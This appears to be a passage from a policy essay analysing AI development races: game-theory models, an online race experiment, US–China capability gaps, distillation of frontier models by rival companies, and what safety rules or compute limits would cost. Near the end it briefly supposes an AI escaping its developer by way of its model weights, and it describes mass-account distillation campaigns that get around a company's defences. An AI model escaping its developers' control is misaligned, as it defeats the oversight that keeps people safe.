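The race makes developers too careless only in the middle row. Adding developers widens the range that row covers and eliminates the bottom row, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Neither threshold depends on the chance of being found out. In Han and his co-authors' example of a short race, the prize is worth 100 points a round and ordinary income is at most 4, so losing some of that income hardly matters. This supports premise 4 for rules that threaten a company's current revenue but not the prize.

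When the race is very long, the prize matters little and the risk of being caught acting unsafely matters a lot. Developers may then be too cautious, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks. The case for this is rather weak, because it depends on safety being expensive. With their figures for income and costs, a 60 percent chance of being caught and a 10 percent chance of a setback, a developer earns about 1.15 points a round if everyone is unsafe and 1 if everyone is safe. Those figures assume that safety costs each developer half its income. If it cost a twentieth, everyone would do better by being safe.

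The "harm" from regulating a short race also excludes effects on people who aren't racing. If a setback does outsiders ten times as much damage as the developers would together have gained from a safe race, then with the same speed advantage, safety is better whenever the risk of a setback exceeds about 4 percent (0.5 ÷ 11.5), rather than 33 percent. The top row is therefore a poor argument against regulating a technology that might kill bystanders.

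### Developers with more influence than others

In the original model, every developer competes with and can copy every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed up to about a thousand simulated developers in networks. In some networks, a few developers had many connections and most had only a few.

Such inequality made unsafe behaviour less common in short races. It narrowed the range in which regulation was useful but didn't eliminate that range. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so it depended on well-connected developers also being richer.

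The researchers then made some of the best-connected developers always play SAFE. A small minority of them could lead many others to play SAFE too. In a long race, fixing the single most connected developer on SAFE was usually enough to bring all the others to it, even when more risk-taking would have been better for the group.

This gives some support to Amodei's hope that a prominent company can start a "race to the top", and counts against the view that one careful developer can't influence the rest. But the frontier has about a dozen developers rather than a thousand, and the simulated developers become safer by copying a successful neighbour. Few developers would copy a company that fell behind because of its precautions. Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied developers' connections but not their ability, so their results don't show what happens when the best-connected company is losing.

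### An experiment with 172 pairs

The closest thing to a direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), in which strangers, paired online, each played a company in a technological race.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe also earned a little more in each round, with 2.4 points instead of 1 against an opponent who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe.

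A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. For a winner who always played Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who played it half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback, and one player's setback didn't hurt anyone else.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The researchers' two main predictions, registered in advance, were that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. People chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time at the higher risk and 55.8 percent at the lower one (*p* = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). Their attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the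 race, didn't significantly predict how often they played Unsafe (*p* = 0.148).

The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, slightly but significantly more than either of the other groups (*p* ≈ 0.049 for each). But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. In regressions that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk had no significant direct effect.

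Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. A positive coefficient in this table means that people were more likely to choose Unsafe.

| Predictor | Coefficient | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead, if both players had just chosen Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | 0.466 | 0.011 |
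| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

After an opponent's Unsafe move, a player's estimated odds of choosing Unsafe are about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers left out the first-round choice, the effect of the opponent's last move was still significant (0.640, *p* = 0.001), but the effect of position no longer was (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to 0.170, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The effect of the opponent's move was only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) in the type of statistical model the researchers had registered in advance.

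All these patterns came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to produce flukes than a test planned beforehand is. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the coefficients don't isolate cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment shows how people behave in a race, but not whether they would have been more careful without one.

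Copying an opponent also made financial sense. These are the average points for players who stick to one choice when the maximum risk is 60 percent:

| | Opponent always Safe | Opponent always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

A player does best by matching the other, so people may have been responding to the payoffs rather than to a fear of losing. Against an opponent who always played Safe, someone who could vary their choices would do even better by playing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, that one move would win by half a step, with less than a 7 percent risk of a setback. When the winner takes nearly everything, a player gains by being very slightly less careful than a careful rival.

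### From a £2 prize to companies and states

A government that fears for its survival has much more at stake than the £2 in the experiment. Higher stakes could make people more careful or more desperate, and the experiment doesn't show which. Companies also have lawyers, safety teams and reputations, and unlike the players, they can talk to each other. The experiment is modest evidence that unsafe behaviour can spread between competitors who don't especially like taking risks, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is at OpenAI or in Beijing.

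People's choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race, which is also weak evidence against the idea that carelessness is a fixed trait. The evidence is weak because one choice among six gambles is a crude measure of recklessness, and because people who began with Unsafe tended to keep choosing it, which looks a little like a trait.

Older industries provide some evidence. In 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient model. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation later listed the pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes. Airlines also compete fiercely, but flying is extremely safe. Regulators can ground an aircraft, and passengers avoid airlines that crash. So competition is more likely to make companies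 careless when customers can't see the danger and nobody can take the product out of use.

### Whether a shared danger slows a race

Economists have published several new models since late 2025, and they disagree about whether the fear of a catastrophe would restrain anyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the bleakest answer, that players race however large the catastrophe is. Suppose that whoever deploys AGI first gains 50 points, and that if either side deploys it, both lose an expected 100. Going first is then worth −50 and going second −100. The difference of 50 would be the same if the expected catastrophe were ten times worse, because both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it.

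It cancels only if the other side will go ahead anyway. If holding back meant nobody deployed AGI, holding back would be worth 0, which is better than −50. The calculation also treats both sides' systems as equally dangerous. Using this model to defend premise 1 is close to circular, because the comparison already assumes that somebody will build AGI whatever the other side does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI, each of which can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

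If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can hold each other to a slower pace ("pacing"), and racing at full speed is not stable. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier. But even when pacing, tied firms pause only while AI isn't too far ahead of safety and race once it is, so an agreement that is possible early may not be possible later.

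Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarizes Fudenberg and Koh's results as showing that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability was dangerous, but the teams in their model made only one decision. Firms that can watch and respond to each other can make more use of the same information.

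Much of this disagreement is about what each side expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and so does *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher. The post lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, which seems sensible because the best choice in Grace's arms-race game also depended on that chance.

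### How much a common rule could change

Gan uses a model of three companies to estimate the risk from racing. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common limit on how much computing power each puts into making AI more capable, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. The extra time helps because safety researchers keep learning.

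Gan took two of his model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also made the prize just attractive enough for the companies to race that fast. So the model can't show that competition is this strong. It is more useful for comparing policies under that assumption.

If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only partway, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Requiring safety work can't replace a speed limit either. If every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would be about 54 percent. Gan thinks the White House accord won't slow the race because its signatories agreed to audits but not to a speed limit.

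These results fit Anthropic's reason for dropping its general promise to pause and support its calls for a rule that binds everyone. They don't show whether premise 4 is true.

Gan separates two reasons why companies go too fast. Companies want to win the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and about 44 percent when it is 25 percent. In the model, both reasons would disappear if every company published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each company's research would advance everyone's AI. Gan notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read the results.

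Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public project could help in some circumstances. In their model, as in Armstrong's, adding a careful developer to the race could make the others less careful.

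### Can talk about a race start one?

If carelessness depends on what developers expect from each other, telling them that their rivals will never stop could make them more careless. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage was dangerous in itself, partly because it might encourage people to cut corners. Because of this warning, Bova and his co-authors wrote "competition" instead of "race" wherever they could.

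The payoffs in the experiment show how this could work. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe should choose Safe only if there is at least a 68 percent chance that the opponent will. If both players start out 75 percent confident that the other will play Safe, both play Safe and get 59 points. If a speech lowers their confidence to 60 percent, both play Unsafe and get about 27 points, and each then has good evidence that the speaker was right about the other.

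Talk can also raise enmity. If a politician persuades the runner-up's government that losing would be twice as bad as it had thought, then under Armstrong's formula the leader can maintain only half as much safety, even though nobody's technology has changed.

None of the researchers has tested this. Han and his co-authors wrote that rhetoric might strongly influence a race but left the question for future work. The players in the experiment could see each other's moves but could not speak. A government may also distrust a rival's speeches, and it can learn a lot by counting the rival's chips and data centres.

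The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a partial precedent. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. Kennedy's government still went ahead with a large build-up, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more of these missiles than the Americans. The Soviet Union had other reasons for its build-up, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so historians can't say how much of the later race came from the false alarm.

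## How close the less careful developers are, and what slowing the leaders would do

Analysts have to compare AI developers using test scores and estimates of how many chips each one has. These measures are much rougher than the missile counts that settled the American argument about the missile gap. But they are good enough to check premise 1, that someone less careful will build AGI first, for individuals, companies and states in turn.

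Most estimates are in months, and "six months behind" can mean two things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, defines the backward-looking gap as how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap as how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Nearly every published figure is backward-looking, because analysts can calculate it from past scores. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires guesses about chips, talent and much else.

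### The man with the warehouse

A developer with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost roughly $30 million, would need about 19 months to repeat the training of GPT-4, a model from March 2023. Repeating xAI's 2025 training of Grok 4 would take about 40 years, based on outside analysts' estimate that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The leading companies don't publish what their newest models cost to train. Before GPT-6 came out, Scott Alexander guessed in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that training it would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Even if Alexander's guess was ten times too high, the man has less than a fiftieth of the money he needs.

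Nobody could have started from nothing with $6 million and matched DeepSeek's famous model of January 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the company claimed to have trained the model for just that amount. That claim once seemed to show that a small group could build advanced AI, but DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, according to figures that Amodei repeated in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk.

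Costs fall quickly once someone has shown that something is possible. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the cost of matching an existing model may fall sixtyfold a year. One commenter thought this estimate was too high, but also thought a common estimate of threefold was too low. If a model costs $50 billion today, the man could afford to match it in nearly seven years at the threefold rate, and in under two years at the sixtyfold rate. By then the leaders would have built better models, so falling costs won't help him finish first unless the leaders stop.

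He could much more easily download an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber tasks and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the Institute's figures without mentioning that they cover only cyber tasks.

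An open-weight model gives an individual nearly the abilities of a frontier model without the cost of training, and he can remove its safeguards. But it doesn't give him the means to train the next one, so premise 1 is very weak for individuals while training needs as many chips as it does now. The more realistic danger is that he misuses a model somebody else built, and he doesn't have to be first to do that. After the frontier companies reach a dangerous ability, society would have a few months to prepare before open-weight models match it.

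### Rival companies

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

A model can lose first place to its own successor, so these figures don't measure exactly how far ahead each company was. But they suggest that a company that released nothing new for six months would usually be overtaken.

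If the leading developer slowed down, the developer that overtook it would probably be American. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Companies stay close partly because they learn from each other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers gossiping, changing jobs and reconstructing rivals' methods from public information. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible can also persuade a company to spend money on it. After o1 showed that reasoning models worked, several other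 companies soon built their own.

Premise 1 is therefore quite plausible for companies. If Anthropic stopped for half a year, a company with lower safety grades could well overtake it. But laws that slowed Anthropic could slow its American rivals too.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

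Other estimates are mostly similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the centre may have a political agenda, and notes that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has been fairly steady. An Epoch comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, which Tom's Hardware cites, puts the gap at six to seven months.

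Stanford's AI Index seems to contradict all this, because it puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says the Stanford report suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage, and Qi repeats the figure in *Global Times*. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces it to users' ratings on Arena. In March the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464.

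If Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Describing the difference as 2.7 percent of the rating is almost meaningless, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change the figure to 1.6 percent, even with the same votes. Voters who ask easy questions may also not notice the difference between a good model and a better one.

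Predictions that China was about to catch up with the US have a poor record so far. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected this in 2025. That December, Epoch scored GPT-5.2 at about 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 145, with uncertainty ranges that didn't overlap.

Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes hold back a finished model for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk analysis from late 2026 adds two months for this reason, putting the true lead at about nine months.

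### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A country seven months behind is a more worrying rival if it is trying hard to be first. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes national programmes to bring it into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the word "race" hides differences between the two countries, since American companies lead in large models and China leads in physical AI such as robots. Alexander thinks China has a "fast follow" strategy, in which it accepts being a year or two behind on models for a decade and tries to win by putting AI into factories and weapons. He says his account comes mostly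 from private conversations, so it is hard to check.

The Chinese government doesn't seem to expect the AI race to end in two or three years, and the best evidence is its response to US chip sales. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and 80,000 Hours reports that the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect its own chip industry. It would hardly turn away good chips to protect an industry that needs ten years to develop if it expected the race to end that soon.

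However, some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alexander says that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, but he makes an exception for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The government could also change its mind, especially if it became convinced that Washington was racing.

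American companies also have reasons to exaggerate Chinese competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about it in 2018 while arguing against limits on facial recognition. Such warnings may still be true, but the companies' interest in avoiding regulation is a reason to check them.

### Whether followers are less careful

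The Future of Life Institute graded Z.ai and Alibaba above xAI, which doesn't fit very well with the common assumption that developers who are behind must be less careful.

Some evidence supports the assumption. Anthropic says Chinese developers release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a developer who copies a model's abilities may not copy its safety measures. Both have an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that copying leaves safety measures out. Training a model on another model's answers to coding problems teaches it to code, but doesn't reproduce the monitoring that the original company uses to catch hackers. Releasing models quickly also leaves less time to test them.

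The Chinese government may be careful in some ways that its companies aren't. Trivium China, a research firm, says Beijing is balancing competitiveness against security risk and control, and discusses reports that the government has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about export controls on model weights. Such controls would also make open-weight models harder to get. Nobody knows how Beijing will react when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi will "license, lock down, or let it rip".

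A follower reaches each level of ability after the leader, so it can read about the leader's accidents and reuse the leader's safety tests. The lag itself isn't evidence of carelessness, and it could help a follower that wanted to be careful.

### Drafting

ChinaTalk uses the term *drafting* for everything that makes it cheaper to follow a leading AI developer than to lead. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with less effort.

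The best-known form is *distillation*. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, defined it as prompting one model to produce outputs that someone can use to train another. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts to do this in more than 16 million exchanges. By September it was accusing five Chinese companies of collecting over 180 million messages in five months.

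Distillation can work very well on small models. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it was trained on 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model. This is weaker evidence about frontier models, because a small model can learn much more from a large one than a large model can from a slightly better one.

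Followers can also save money by waiting. Frontier companies pay high prices for new training data and reinforcement learning environments that sell for much less a few months later. Followers can also adopt methods the leader has already shown to work, and some may steal secrets.

Some people think distillation is overrated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs is a good way to start, but denies that it is the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely impact of the campaigns that Anthropic reported "very mixed". Much distillation just cleans up existing data, which many models can do.

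Copying may also have a ceiling. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reasons was that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it difficult to surpass Claude. (Another outlet reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.)

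### Where the 13 months comes from

ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, of how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP looked at how much models have improved as computing power has grown. Heffernan says IFP used Epoch's index for this. IFP concluded that the advantage in computing power should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months.

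The measured lead is about half that. To see how much of the difference distillation could explain, IFP used the little experimental evidence available, such as DeepSeek's, and estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These numbers fit a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. With a *k*-fold advantage, the lead in months is then

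3.25 × log₂ *k*.

Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

The rule is less precise than it looks. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and at his rate a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months. China would then be getting 8 to 22 months of help. Some of the help that IFP attributes to distillation could instead come from clever Chinese algorithms or uncounted chips. ChinaTalk argues that the algorithms probably don't explain much, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. It estimates that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

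Heim compares a country with fewer chips to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make one excellent product. If a Chinese company put a large share of its chips into a single model, that model could be closer to the frontier than you would expect from China's total number of chips.

### If the leaders carry on

If nothing else changed, the lead would stay at about 6.5 months, but the United States was already trying to widen it in late 2026. According to IFP figures in Mint, Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their computing power abroad and get another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing both would leave them with about 55 percent of their present supply and, under the rule above, widen the American lead by 2.8 months, to about 9.3.

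Stopping distillation completely would add at most another 6.5 months. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude, where some resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but it still has to show customers the software the model writes for them.

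Some developers already show signs of strain. Tencent's president told analysts that the company's model training would slow down, and Tom's Hardware repeats a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases. But large companies have stockpiled chips, and middlemen may find chips to rent in places the new rules don't cover.

### If the leaders limit their computing power

The table applies the 3.25-month rule to a scenario in which American companies permanently use less computing power for their new models than they otherwise would. In the middle column, copying stays as useful to Chinese companies as having four times as many chips. In the last column, they can't copy anything.

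| American computing power | Lead if copying stays as useful | Lead with no copying |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half | 3.25 months | 9.75 months |
| A quarter | None | 6.5 months |
| An eighth | None | 3.25 months |

The true figure should be between the two columns, and closer to the last one as the lead shrinks, because a developer that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. This is why ChinaTalk expects limits like these to use up a good part of the American lead, but not all of it. Tighter chip controls could make up for some of the loss. A halving would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, and cutting off China's rented and smuggled chips would restore 2.8 of them.

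Unfortunately, the same arithmetic means that a modest limit doesn't slow AI down much. Halving computing power would delay each new level of ability by only 3.25 months. Amodei has said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but to delay everything by a year, American companies would have to cut their computing power about thirteenfold. That would leave them about one month ahead of China, even if China couldn't copy anything. A two-year delay would put China well ahead.

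ChinaTalk also considers limits on using AI to automate AI research. This rule can't measure the effect of those limits, which might slow the leaders far more than a cut in chips would.

### If the leaders delay their releases

American companies could instead keep building at full speed but test each new model for an extra six months before releasing it. ChinaTalk suggests that if copying American models gains China about six months, the delay might leave the gap between the two countries roughly unchanged, because China would have to wait six months longer to copy each model.

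The effect of slowing American companies depends on how much the delay also slows Chinese companies. ChinaTalk assumes that American companies now hold a finished model for two months before releasing it, and that Chinese companies match it seven months after its release.

| Share of the six-month delay passed on to China | Lead counting unreleased models | Lead counting only released models |
|---|---|---|
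| None | 9 months | 1 month |
| Half | 12 months | 4 months |
| All | 15 months | 7 months |

The lead that matters for national security doesn't shrink in any row, and it may grow. But in the first two rows, the public would see China catching up, and politicians might demand an end to the delays. American companies would also lose sales, though ChinaTalk doesn't think all of those customers would go to Chinese companies.

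A release delay gives testers more time to find ways a model could be misused, but it does little about the danger from models a company uses only internally. ChinaTalk accepts that such a delay isn't pacing.

### What would reverse these results

The most important assumption is that copying matters a lot. If Chinese companies have stayed within 6.5 months of the lead almost entirely through their own work, the last column of the computing table is wrong, and cutting computing to a quarter would end the American lead. A release delay would then have the result shown in the top row of the second table.

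The calculations also assume that the advantage in chips doesn't change for other reasons. If American companies froze their computing power and China doubled its own every year, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in four years. China could do this if Washington sold it chips, but it couldn't do it soon with its own. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, quotes an IFP estimate that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026.

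A leading company could lose its whole lead overnight if its best model were stolen. If it keeps that model unreleased for eight months instead of two, it has to protect it from spies for four times as long while earning less revenue from it.

If AI systems start doing most AI research, a month's lead may matter much more than it does now. A leader that slowed down would then lose research speed as well as some of its lead, and a rule based on past progress would badly underestimate the loss. This is the strongest reason to distrust the reassuring numbers, because the people who most want to slow down also most expect AI to speed up its own development.

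Finally, all the American leaders have to slow down together. If only one slows down, the lead that matters is the three months or less between American companies.

### What safety rules would cost

Most existing safety laws require much less than a slowdown. Alexander estimated how far the California and New York laws and a similar federal proposal would set the United States back in its competition with China.

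He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work itself, about a thousandth of his lowest guess for the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him the full burden, including delay and complexity, would be nearer 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for possible future rules on outside audits and tracking chips. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

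At his rate of one to two years for a tenfold advantage, this would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days.

Alexander considers the objection that his cost estimate is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might pass. One rule that raised costs by 10 percent would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 days. Ten would double the cost of training and shorten the lead by three and a half to seven months, which is a serious loss. He answers that chip policy matters far more. Letting Nvidia sell freely to China would reduce the tenfold advantage to about twofold, which at his rate would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. He finds it strange that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, such as Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, have supported selling more chips.

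A better objection is that a cheap rule can still cause a long delay. If a law made a company wait three months for an inspector before training could start, the company would lose three months however little the inspection cost. Alexander's guess at the cost of training GPT-6 may also be far too high. If training cost $2.5 billion, the tests alone would add 1 percent. And his estimate doesn't cover the speed limits Amodei proposed in 2026, which are meant to slow companies down.

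Alexander also thinks safety rules might lengthen the lead. Securing model weights so that an AI can't escape also makes them harder for Chinese spies to steal, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. These benefits are difficult to measure, but they wouldn't have to be large to outweigh a loss of a few days.

### How large a lead would be enough

Better estimates of the US lead over China may not settle the argument. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She found that people who hear that China is behind on models tend to mention another Chinese advantage, such as talent or electricity.

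Qian doesn't think these advantages would let China overtake during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips.

In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei imagined a two-year American lead and said the country might use six months of it to make its AI safe. If today's lead is about nine months, as ChinaTalk says, the same share, a quarter, would be a little over two months. Anthropic's six-week delay fits within that, but the extra year or two that Amodei now hopes for doesn't.
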